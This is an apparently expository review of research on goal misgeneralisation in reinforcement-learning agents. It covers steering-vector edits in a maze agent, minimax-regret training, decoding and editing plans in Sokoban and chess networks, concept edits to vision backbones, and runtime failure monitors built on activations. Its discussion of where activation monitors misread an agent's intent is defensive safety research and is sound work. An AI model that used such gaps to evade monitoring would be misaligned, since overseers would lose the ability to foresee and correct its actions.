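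How the vectors transfer between mazes partly supports this reading. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, whereas a vector for a general desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is. The top-right vector transfers more widely, as expected if it represents a location that all the mazes share. But in one target maze the agent went up and then right without quite reaching the corner, and a vector from a very small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one.

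These asymmetries matter for safety because the vector edits that would correct the agent are the two that fail. The designers wanted it to go to the cheese rather than the corner, but both edits that work make it less likely to pursue the cheese or more likely to pursue the corner. An engineer could try raising channel 55 at the cheese's location, but the measurements above don't cover this because the researchers had removed the cheese. The study shows that activation edits can change which goal an agent pursues, but not that they can correct goal misgeneralisation.

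### How far this counts as detecting a goal

The maze made the search easier. Mini and colleagues already knew both candidate goals from Langosco and colleagues' work, and they could move the cheese freely. The channels are also laid out like the maze, so a person could spot the right ones by eye. A driving planner that compresses the scene into a list of 384 numbers has no such layout to inspect, and its developers may not know which unwanted goals to look for.

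Reading the channels also doesn't show whether the agent will pursue the cheese. When Mini and colleagues swapped in activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the agent generally ignored that location, even though the channels now encoded cheese there. A monitor that read only these channels would therefore report cheese whether or not the agent was about to pursue it. The regression, however, predicts the agent's choice from the layout of the maze, so it needs no access to the network.

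*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can miss its target because its internal map is wrong. Decoding the map helps to distinguish this from an unwanted goal. To learn where an agent is heading, an engineer might look for its plan instead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) describes channels that represent a plan in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

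The results don't seem to be specific to one network. Turner repeated the cheese-vector edit on Langosco and colleagues' other networks, and it worked on nearly all of them. The exception was the n = 1 network, which was trained with the cheese always in the corner square and never detours to reach it. The evidence was weak for n = 2, which rarely pursues cheese, and the effect was less clean for n = 14. Turner judged these cases from plots of individual mazes, and all the networks share an architecture and a task.

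### Where to look for candidate goals

An engineer who doesn't know the candidate goals can infer some of them from the training history. In Brown and Young's experiments, maze agents chose between pairs of coloured shapes, and their preferences depended on their training in consistent ways. Shape usually counted for more than colour. If both training stages rewarded objects that shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value that feature more. It also valued the second object's new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore leave an agent with different preferences.

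Brown and Young also built a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts these preferences without running the agent. It represents an agent by a few variables w, which determine the probability Π that it reaches a given object. It then simulates training by adjusting w to increase

J = Π(goal) + τH(Π(goal))

The first term rewards reaching the training goal. The second, where H is entropy and τ sets its weight, keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The final w gives predictions for pairs of objects that the agent has never encountered together. The method fits the observed choices well and generalizes to types of training sequence it was not fitted on. If something similar holds for driving planners that learn by imitation and then by reinforcement, cues rewarded in both stages would be worth testing first. So far the evidence comes from 8-by-8 mazes with one or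 two objects.

Tests of which goal an agent has need to measure its skill as well as its preference. In the simplified maze of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so a tester who recorded only which object it reached could mistake wandering for a preference. The random agent takes 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent.

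Another option is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a decision tree to cross a small grid where the lava stays in place and the goal is always in the top-right corner. The tree's rules show that it has not learned the general task, and in tests the agent gets stuck when the goal or the lava moves. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, but getting stuck is closer to a lack of skill. The example still shows that people can find a problem by reading a policy's rules, before running any tests. It is hard to see, though, how a tree small enough to read could drive a car from camera images.

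### Training the unwanted goal away

Developers who can retrain the agent may be able to prevent the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, change how training selects its mazes. Their method relies on regret, the gap between the best possible return in a maze θ and the return that the policy π achieves:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

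Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return V over a fixed mix of mazes. Minimax regret instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst possible mix:

min over π, max over Λ, of E[G(π, θ)], with θ drawn from Λ

Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner gets the best possible return in 99% of mazes and at worst gets nothing in the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the optimum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can produce this agent. An adversary that selects mazes for high regret would choose only from the 1%, where regret can be as high as 1, so the agent would have to learn to find the cheese.

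Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training permits a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the share of revealing mazes is no larger than the training error ε. They also prove that minimax-regret training, which minimizes the worst-case regret, rules out such a policy. Because the policy observes the whole maze, some policy is optimal in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mix of mazes, including the mix it meets after deployment.

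Regret also measures how severe the failure is. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), earlier work defined goal-directedness formally but never specified how low the reward must be for a policy to count as misgeneralising.

In practice, a program has to find the high-regret mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such programs. The first, PLR⊥, samples mazes from the ordinary training mix and keeps those with the highest estimated regret for further training. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the mazes it has kept. To estimate regret, both need an estimate of the best possible return in each maze. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that maze, and an idealised "oracle" version calculates the true maximum with a graph algorithm.

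The tests used new grid worlds, including one where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In that world, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. Every regret-based method succeeded when that share was 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. In a second world, where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training also succeeded with 1% of mazes as exceptions. ACCEL with the oracle succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

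The third world shows how the approach can fail. The agent collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in most training mazes, so it makes sense to collect them all, but the test mazes have ten keys and only three chests. With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom gets a high return in the revealing mazes by chance, so the highest return on record is too low, the estimated regret is too small, and the program passes over those mazes. Researchers are still working on better estimates, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

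The method also needs revealing mazes. If the original mix contains none, PLR⊥ cannot select any, though ACCEL can succeed if its random changes create them. The reward must also be correct in these unusual mazes. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) resumes an agent's training in the cheese maze with a different source of feedback, preferences supplied by a language model.

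For an agent like the maze-solving mouse, retraining on high-regret mazes is the better remedy if a simulator is available, because it can teach the agent to pursue the cheese, which neither vector edit achieved. The developer doesn't need to know the unwanted goal in advance, but the simulator must be able to produce situations where pursuing that goal earns a low reward. Activation edits take far less compute, since a steering vector requires only two runs of the network and no training. They are most useful for testing what a frozen policy responds to, and the results can suggest which situations to add to the simulator.

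## Reading an agent's plan before it acts

The maze agent's cheese channels show where the cheese is, but not whether the agent will go there. A monitor would be more useful if it could read the agent's next several moves. Researchers have studied how to do this mainly in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

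In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, and it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. The agent has no built-in search procedure or simulator for trying out moves, so it must have learned any planning it does during training.

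The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a convolutional network with memory. It has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs all three layers three times, in passes called "ticks". The memory carries over between ticks and between moves, so the network can build up a plan gradually.

### The plan is a map of arrows

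Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might store its plan square by square, and they tested two concepts. The first is whether the agent will step onto a square again and, if so, in which direction. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play 3,000 episodes and labelled each moment in hindsight.

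They trained linear probes on these labels. The smallest probes receive only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Baseline probes receive the raw board instead. The score is macro F1, which measures how well a probe finds the true cases of each value without false alarms, then averages the results equally over the five values. Without equal weighting, "never" would dominate the score because it is the right answer for most squares.

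| Probe input | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Layer 3, 3-by-3 patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Adding the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline scores but improves the layer 3 scores only slightly. So the memory for a square contains most of the information about what will happen there. The baselines are easy to beat, though, because a linear probe applied to a small patch of the board cannot compute a route. The editing experiments below are stronger evidence.

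The researchers also tested whether the network stores a timed list of moves, such as "left in two steps, up in three". Probes predicting the action one to ten steps ahead did only a little better on the network's activations than on the raw board, even though they had access to a whole layer. The plan seems to be a map of arrows that shows where a box will go but not when.

### How the plan forms and changes

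When Bush and colleagues decoded the arrows at successive ticks, they saw paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. In one level, the first path would have pushed a box into a corridor where it blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, the arrows followed a longer route that avoided this. The arrows also changed course when the researchers put a wall across a planned route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows sometimes stayed on the old route. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such revisions happen.

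A more systematic test held the agent still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the decoded plan became a better prediction of the agent's later behaviour. Planning also took longer when the problem was further away. Some levels had a corridor that an obvious first push would seal off. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half when it was 14 squares long.

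In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC for about 2 billion steps and tested it on harder levels. Their box-push probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in a loop near the start without touching a box. The probe's F1 score averaged 51% at the start of these loops, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early loops, so most of them probably serve to give the agent more time to plan.

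The plan is therefore hardest for a monitor to read in the first few moves, when a bad push can already make the level unsolvable.

### Making the agent follow a different plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the arrows control behaviour by writing new ones into the network. Each probe has one vector for each of the five values, and they added the vector for the desired value to the activation at the chosen square.

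The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent can walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it can push a box along a short or a long route. The agent takes the short option when its activations are not edited. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had moved past that point. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length.

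| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The best layers for reading and editing again differed. Probes read box pushes most accurately in layer 2, but edits to the box's route worked best in layer 3. For the agent's path, the random controls' success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors, so a single set would have been a poor control.

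Success also fell when the researchers scaled the vectors too far down or too far up. Editing more squares along the long route helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones, probably because the combined change pushed activations outside their normal range. The right strength also depends on the network, as a nine-layer DRC and a ResNet (a convolutional network without memory) both needed vectors four times as large.

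These edits made the agent less efficient by design. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its play, using 200 corridor levels that it never solves unaided. Writing in one or two correct arrows let it solve levels from this set, whereas the vector edits that would have corrected the maze agent did not work. The choice of layer was again critical. In layer 2, an arrow for the agent's step worked very well, but an arrow for the box did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow.

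Making the agent wait also let it solve the vast majority of these levels. If a system can stop safely, pausing is a simpler fix than editing its activations.

Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test. They took about 24,000 data points from hard levels and tried to change a single planned move. They made the smallest change that raised the probe's reading for the new direction to a chosen level, and they set the readings for the other directions to zero. The results were much weaker:

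| Probe | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box is next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target is next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best-case figure, an edit counts as successful if any of the three alternative directions works without leaving the box obviously stuck. Much of the gap between the two box-push figures comes from edits that called for a harmful push, which the agent tended not to make. When the edits stopped, the agent usually returned to a better plan. To make a detour last, an engineer may therefore have to keep editing until the agent is past the decision.

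The two sets of success rates aren't directly comparable, because Bush and colleagues counted whole levels, all of which could still be solved by the edited route, while Taufeeque and colleagues counted single moves, some of which would have spoiled the puzzle. Even so, it is surprising that edits to the agent's steps worked best in one study and hardly at all in the other. This is probably because the arrows for the agent's own steps matter only while it is walking freely. It was walking freely in Bush and colleagues' levels with two walking routes, but in the ordinary play that Taufeeque and colleagues tested, it is often pushing a box, and the box arrows then determine its moves.

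### Reading the plan without probes

In a later study of path channels, Taufeeque et al. read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the DRC's hidden state, 32 in each layer, and found that 59 of them store parts of the plan. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can store two pushes that start from the same square but happen at different times.

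The researchers checked these labels by erasing what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The path group is larger, so the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the share by 41.3%.

They then examined the weights that build the plan. Small filters, called plan-extension kernels, copy activation from one square to the next. Simplified to one row of the board, the rule for the "push right" channel a is:

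new a(x) = a(x) + f·a(x − 1) + b·a(x + 1)

The weight f extends a path forwards from a box, and b extends it backwards from a target. Other kernels let the path turn. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels pass back along the path until the path fades and another route can grow. When two directions compete for one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Four more networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels.

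The agent studied by Taufeeque et al. usually picks the shorter of two routes, as its reward encourages. But when they started its network with two half-built plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. It seems to favour the path that connects first and most strongly, which in normal play is usually the shortest. A tester who watched only normal play could easily mistake this for a preference for short routes.

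Reading channels directly also improves editing, at least for the agent's steps, where the success rate rose from 20.7% with probes to 53.2%. For box pushes it rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%, which is within the margins of error. According to Taufeeque et al., the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The most effective edits, which succeeded 99.7% of the time, were to four channels that encode only the next action. An engineer can control the agent almost completely through these channels, but they reveal what it will do only one move in advance.

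All three studies found that the network stores a plan and acts on it, but they differ on whether it searches, meaning that it compares several plans and picks the best. Bush and colleagues saw signs of search in the revised arrows. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this sense, because they found no stored value for each plan. The path-channel study is closer to Bush and colleagues' view, since it shows rival paths growing side by side and treats their strength as a rough value. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, so they are not fully independent.

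### Look-ahead in chess

There is also evidence of look-ahead outside Sokoban, in the chess network Leela Chess Zero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested Leela on tactical puzzles with a single best line of play. They replaced activations with those from another position, and the effect on the network's choice of move was unusually large at the squares where later moves in the line would land. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that its look-ahead covers more than one line, though this behavior varies greatly between positions.

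However, look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and argues that learned priors override the look-ahead. If so, a monitor that decoded only the look-ahead could predict a move the network does not make.

### What carries over to cars and robots

In Sokoban, a monitor could decode the arrows at every step and check whether any of them push a box into a dead end. If one does, there might be dozens of moves left to pause the agent, edit the plan or hand over control. But for each direction, 7–9% of the pushes that Bush and colleagues' layer 2 probe predicted were wrong, and the probe missed a similar share of real ones. The network also forms bad routes that it soon drops, so the alarm should wait until the arrows settle, which uses up some of the warning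 time.

The Sokoban agent's plan was easy to read partly because the board is fully visible and changes only when the agent moves, so hindsight labels reflect the agent's own choices. A car's position three seconds from now also depends on other drivers, so a probe trained on driving logs could learn to forecast traffic rather than read the plan.

The second is the match between the board and the network, which has separate activations for each square. The match was imperfect, and Taufeeque et al. had to correct for channels shifted by a square or two. Gagvani and colleagues' driving planner has no such match, because its query has no spatial layout and its visual tokens follow the camera image rather than the road. Bush and colleagues expect the same difficulty with simple fully connected networks that control simulated robots. An engineer would have to probe the whole layer instead.

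Researchers also knew which concepts to look for. Obvious candidates are changing lanes or stopping at the next light for a car, and the next object to grasp for a robot arm. The closest equivalent in Sokoban is the next box. The probe predicted it fairly well, but edits rarely changed it. Similar probes on a robot might give a useful warning without offering a way to steer it.

A network may not need memory to form a plan that a probe can read. Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet works out its plan from scratch at every step, yet a probe on all its layers predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%. Pausing such a network would not improve its plan, because the network carries nothing over from one step to the next.

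Many driving planners output a short plan. Gagvani and colleagues' planner produces a five-second path, which a monitor can check without reading any activations. A probe is worth adding only if it reveals something the path doesn't show, such as a turn eight seconds away. To test this, an engineer could train one probe on the activations and another on the output path, recent motion and route instruction, then compare their predictions on new drives.

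## Editing what a vision backbone represents

A planner or robot policy built on a pretrained vision backbone inherits the backbone's mistakes. If the backbone represents a car on a billboard as a real car, every later stage works from that error. An edit to the backbone also affects every later stage, so it can correct the whole system or damage parts that worked. Most of the evidence on such edits comes from image classifiers, where right and wrong answers are easy to count.

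### Locating a concept in an image network

A convolutional backbone such as ResNet50 turns an image into a coarse grid, with up to 2,048 values at each position. A transformer backbone keeps a token for each image patch and often adds a class token that summarises the whole image. In both designs, a researcher can look for meaningful directions in the values at one position.

The older approach is to use a probe or a difference of means to find a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's activations that represents a visual concept such as a watermark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a correction called P-ClArC, which adds a layer to a trained network to erase this direction from its activations. Further training could undo the correction if the network learns to represent the watermark along a different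 direction.

The correction also does damage if the watermark's direction overlaps with useful ones. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found strong correlations between the vectors for such artifacts and those for other concepts. It therefore applies the correction only when a test indicates that the artifact is present.

Methods that need no labels extract many concepts at once, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, describe them as versions of one problem:

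A ≈ ZD

Each row of A is an activation, each row of D is a concept's direction, and Z records how much of each concept each activation contains. K-means clustering allows one concept per activation, principal component analysis requires directions at right angles to each other, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a few concepts per activation. SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than the older methods at the same sparsity.

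In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 49,152 features on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. They used every token from the second-to-last layer, so they could map where in an image each feature was active. One feature responded to the printed word "milk".

Replacing CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes, from 68.25% to 64.82%. Turning off the features most often active for each class reduced accuracy sharply, while turning off random features had little effect until many were gone.

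Lim and colleagues also studied a version of CLIP that other researchers had adapted to new tasks by training extra input tokens. On most of the 11 tasks, nearly the same features were prominent before and after adaptation, even where accuracy rose sharply. The gain in accuracy came mainly from new links between existing features and the answers. A controller could likewise use an existing feature in a new way, so the feature's name doesn't show how the controller uses it.

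### How many features can be steered

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features have a specific effect on CLIP's output. They set one feature to a high value on every patch and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Their score is, in effect:

S = average over images of Σ (P̃(v) − P(v))²

P(v) and P̃(v) are the probabilities of word v before and after the edit. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and a feature that spreads it evenly over n words scores about 1/n. A feature counted as steerable if it scored above 0.10, equivalent to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

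In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 (11%) were steerable, and about 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word. Typically, 10–15% of features in the deeper layers were steerable. CLIP's own neurons were steerable at a similar rate, but there are far fewer of them. When a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons were sampled, the features could steer towards about 550 of the words and the neurons towards about 50.

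These figures provide little evidence about control. The test used an edit strength of 150, and larger values changed nothing further, so it measures whether a feature can dominate the output, not whether a modest edit is precise. A feature for distance or motion might also count as unsteerable because no single word in the vocabulary describes it.

### A classifier that relies on the background

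Waterbirds is a standard test of whether an image classifier relies on misleading cues. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *SAGE* (2026), 95% of the training images pair the bird with its usual background, so a network trained on them can do well by relying on the background. CLIP was not trained on this dataset but also misclassifies birds because of their backgrounds.

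Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, traced the background cue to particular parts of several backbones. They first split the final image vector z into contributions from attention heads and other components:

z = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N

They then compared each component's contribution with CLIP's text vectors for places such as "beach", "forest" and "marsh". A component scored highly if its projection onto these vectors rose and fell with that of the whole image. They chose the ten components most strongly associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each one's contribution with its average over the dataset. These components are parts of the original network rather than SAE features, but the procedure of finding the cue, suppressing it and testing each group is the same.

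| Bird and background | CLIP before | CLIP after | DINOv2 before | DINOv2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 81.4% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 50.7% | 74.6% | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| Landbird on water | 53.4% | 74.4% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 85.7% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

DINOv2, a backbone trained on images without labels, had little room to improve. CLIP's accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points on birds with unusual backgrounds and fell by about 10 on the others. Its average accuracy over the four groups rose from 72.7% to 79.0%.

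That average gives unusual backgrounds half the weight. If 95% of images had the usual background and the two kinds of bird were equally common, the edit would lower CLIP's overall accuracy from 91.3% to 83.1%. It raises overall accuracy only if at least 30% of backgrounds are unusual. A misleading cue on the road is also likely to be right most of the time, so an engineer would have to justify such an edit by the severity of the rare failures, and then check how much it worsens performance in ordinary driving.

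Joseph and colleagues tried the same kind of correction with SAE features. They zeroed features that were more active on images with the misleading cue than on images without it. They tested this on Waterbirds, on celebrity photographs where the task is to identify the person's sex and the misleading cue is blond hair, and on pictures of objects with a wrong label written on them.

| Test | Accuracy on the worst group or attacked images | Accuracy elsewhere |
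|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, strict selection | 77.8% → 81.1% | Overall: 92.8% → 93.6% |
| Celebrities, relaxed selection | 77.8% → 86.7% | Overall: 92.8% → 94.7% |
| Waterbirds, strict selection | 22.4% → 24.6% | Overall: 68.8% → 69.0% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed selection | 22.4% → 36.6% | Overall: 68.8% → 70.1% |
| Written labels, three datasets | 66% → 72%, 63% → 67%, 54% → 79% | ImageNet: down 0.7 points |

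The strict rule selected features whose removal improved both overall and worst-group accuracy on validation images, while the relaxed rule allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%. The choice of features mattered, since removing random ones barely improved worst-group accuracy.

The gains on the celebrity photographs and Waterbirds are the best results from 12 layers and several SAEs, so they may be smaller on new images. The celebrity percentages are also consistent with a worst group of 180 photographs, in which case the strict edit corrected only six more of them.

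The written-label result is stronger, and it came from removing about 1% of the features. But removing them is risky for driving, because features that respond to writing could help a car read a speed limit or a "road closed" sign. A small drop in ImageNet accuracy doesn't show whether the car can still read them.

Editing the final image vector may work better for backgrounds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split CLIP's final vector into 50 concepts and removed those linked to the background, which improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. But correcting one cue can make a model rely more on another, a problem that *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the "whac-a-mole dilemma".

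Another option is to keep the cue in the backbone and change how later layers use it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested bird classifiers that relied heavily on the background. With the backgrounds removed from the test images, the networks reached close to 94% accuracy even on the worst group. They had learned what the birds looked like, so retraining only the last layer could make better use of that information.

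### Whether a second autoencoder finds the same feature

Because an SAE starts from random values, two training runs can produce different features. Fel and colleagues measured this on DINOv2 by pairing the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the paired directions. A standard TopK SAE scored 0.54, where 1 means identical directions. Their archetypal SAE, which keeps each direction close to a weighted average of real activations, scored 0.93 with almost the same reconstruction quality.

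*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the explanation for why archetypal SAEs are consistent between runs. Those SAEs all started from the same cluster centres, and an ordinary SAE given the same starting point was even more consistent. The consistency may therefore come from the shared starting point, in which case it is weak evidence that the features are real.

For an engineer, it matters more whether removing the "same" feature has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs in each of three settings and compared the effects of removing matched features:

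ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²

δ₁ is the change in the backbone's output when the first feature is removed, δ₂ is the change for its match, and the sums run over test images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, meaning that the two effects differed by no more than half the size of the first. The pass rate was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP (a network similar to CLIP) and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

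In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 closest matches by direction failed. Two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Comparing what each feature adds to the edited layer predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of pairs, without running the rest of the backbone.

An edit can still work if its feature appears in only one SAE. But the developer has to store that exact SAE with the network, and if they retrain the SAE, they have to choose the features and test the edit again.

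### From a backbone edit to a control error

Image classification depends on different information from driving or grasping. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, extracted 32,000 concepts from DINOv2 and measured how much each contributed to classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth. The tasks often shared few of these concepts. Depth estimation relied on three families of cues available from a single camera. An edit could damage these cues without changing a classifier's answers, and a controller that uses them to judge the distance to the car ahead may then brake too late.

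Some concepts are also easy to mistake for shortcuts. Fel and colleagues found "elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object. Classifiers use these concepts to recognise the object, so deleting them because they look like background features would remove useful evidence.

Robot policies need local detail that a summary of the whole image can lose. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) replaced DINOv2's patch tokens with their average and retrained the same control network on simulated manipulation tasks, and the success rate fell from 32.28% to 9.94%. The average still had enough information to identify the scene, but not the detail the robot needed. An edit to the backbone might also remove this detail from the patch tokens and still pass a test on the class token.

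In video backbones, features that stay steady from frame to frame would be useful for a controller, but they may also make each edit riskier. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained one SAE to keep its features steady in this way. Removing its ten most important features cut a probe's accuracy at recognising actions from 20.2% to 10.9%, whereas removing the top 50 from a standard SAE lowered accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points.

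A controller needs its own test, as a simple example shows. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 30 metres away, and brakes at v²/(2D), where v is its speed and D is its estimate of the distance. The correct braking is 3.75 m/s². If a backbone edit raises the first estimate to 33 metres, the braking falls to 3.41 m/s², even though a classifier would still label the vehicle correctly.

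The outcome depends on whether the error is proportional or constant. If every estimate is 10% too high, the error shrinks as the car approaches the vehicle, and the car brakes a little harder and still stops in time. If every estimate is 3 metres too high, the car hits the vehicle at about 4.5 m/s. The two edits have the same effect on the first frame, so only closed-loop testing can distinguish them.

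No published study appears to have suppressed a named concept in a vision backbone and measured the effect on closed-loop driving or manipulation. The closest work makes cruder changes. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) removed or shuffled visual tokens while a model drove in simulation. In one example with a stationary vehicle ahead, the car slowed less and ended up closer to the vehicle with 75% of the visual tokens removed than with the tokens shuffled. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) tests the link from visual features to actions more directly, but only on recorded trajectories.

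A car may not brake even when a hazard stays visible in its backbone. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examines this failure in driving models. In simulated scenes, the models' planned paths ran into the obstacle 58.1% of the time at familiar sites and 65.0% at new ones. The problem got worse in closed loop, when the model could replan as it approached.

Engineers could fill much of the gap with existing tools. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses the CARLA driving simulator to create images that differ in only one concept. Such images would show whether an edited backbone still represents a pedestrian or a brake light. Engineers could then test the car's driving in matched scenes. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) tested an early driving network in 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs and another 20 with and without other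 vehicles, and the network responded correctly in all of them. Repeating such tests before and after a backbone edit would show whether the car still brakes in response to stop signs and other vehicles.

Until someone runs those tests, editing the backbone makes most sense when its representation is wrong, as when writing on an object causes the network to misclassify it. If the representation is right but the planner misuses it, the edit belongs later in the network. For example, a planner that uses the car ahead as a substitute for a green light still needs information about that car to keep a safe distance.

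## Detecting a coming failure from activations while the system runs

A runtime monitor lets an engineer leave the policy alone until a failure seems likely, whereas a permanent edit to a backbone affects every frame, including those the network already handles correctly. The monitor turns the activations at each step into a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. To build one, the engineer collects runs of the policy, decides which steps count as warnings, fits a detector, sets the threshold on other runs and chooses what the system should do after an alarm.

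### Labelling steps and scoring them

*SAFE* (2025) uses the simplest labels. Every step of a failed run counts as a failure and every step of a successful run as a success, so nobody has to find the moment when things went wrong. The detector is a small network that reads the last layer of a frozen VLA. One version scores each step separately and adds up the scores:

s_t = σ(g(h₁)) + σ(g(h₂)) + … + σ(g(h_t))

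Here g is the small network and h_t is the activation at step t. A second version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps.

When each label covers a whole run, a useless detector can score well. In one simulator that *SAFE* uses, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failed run continues until time runs out. A detector that only counted steps would perfectly separate successes from failures. *SAFE* therefore cuts all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one for evaluation.

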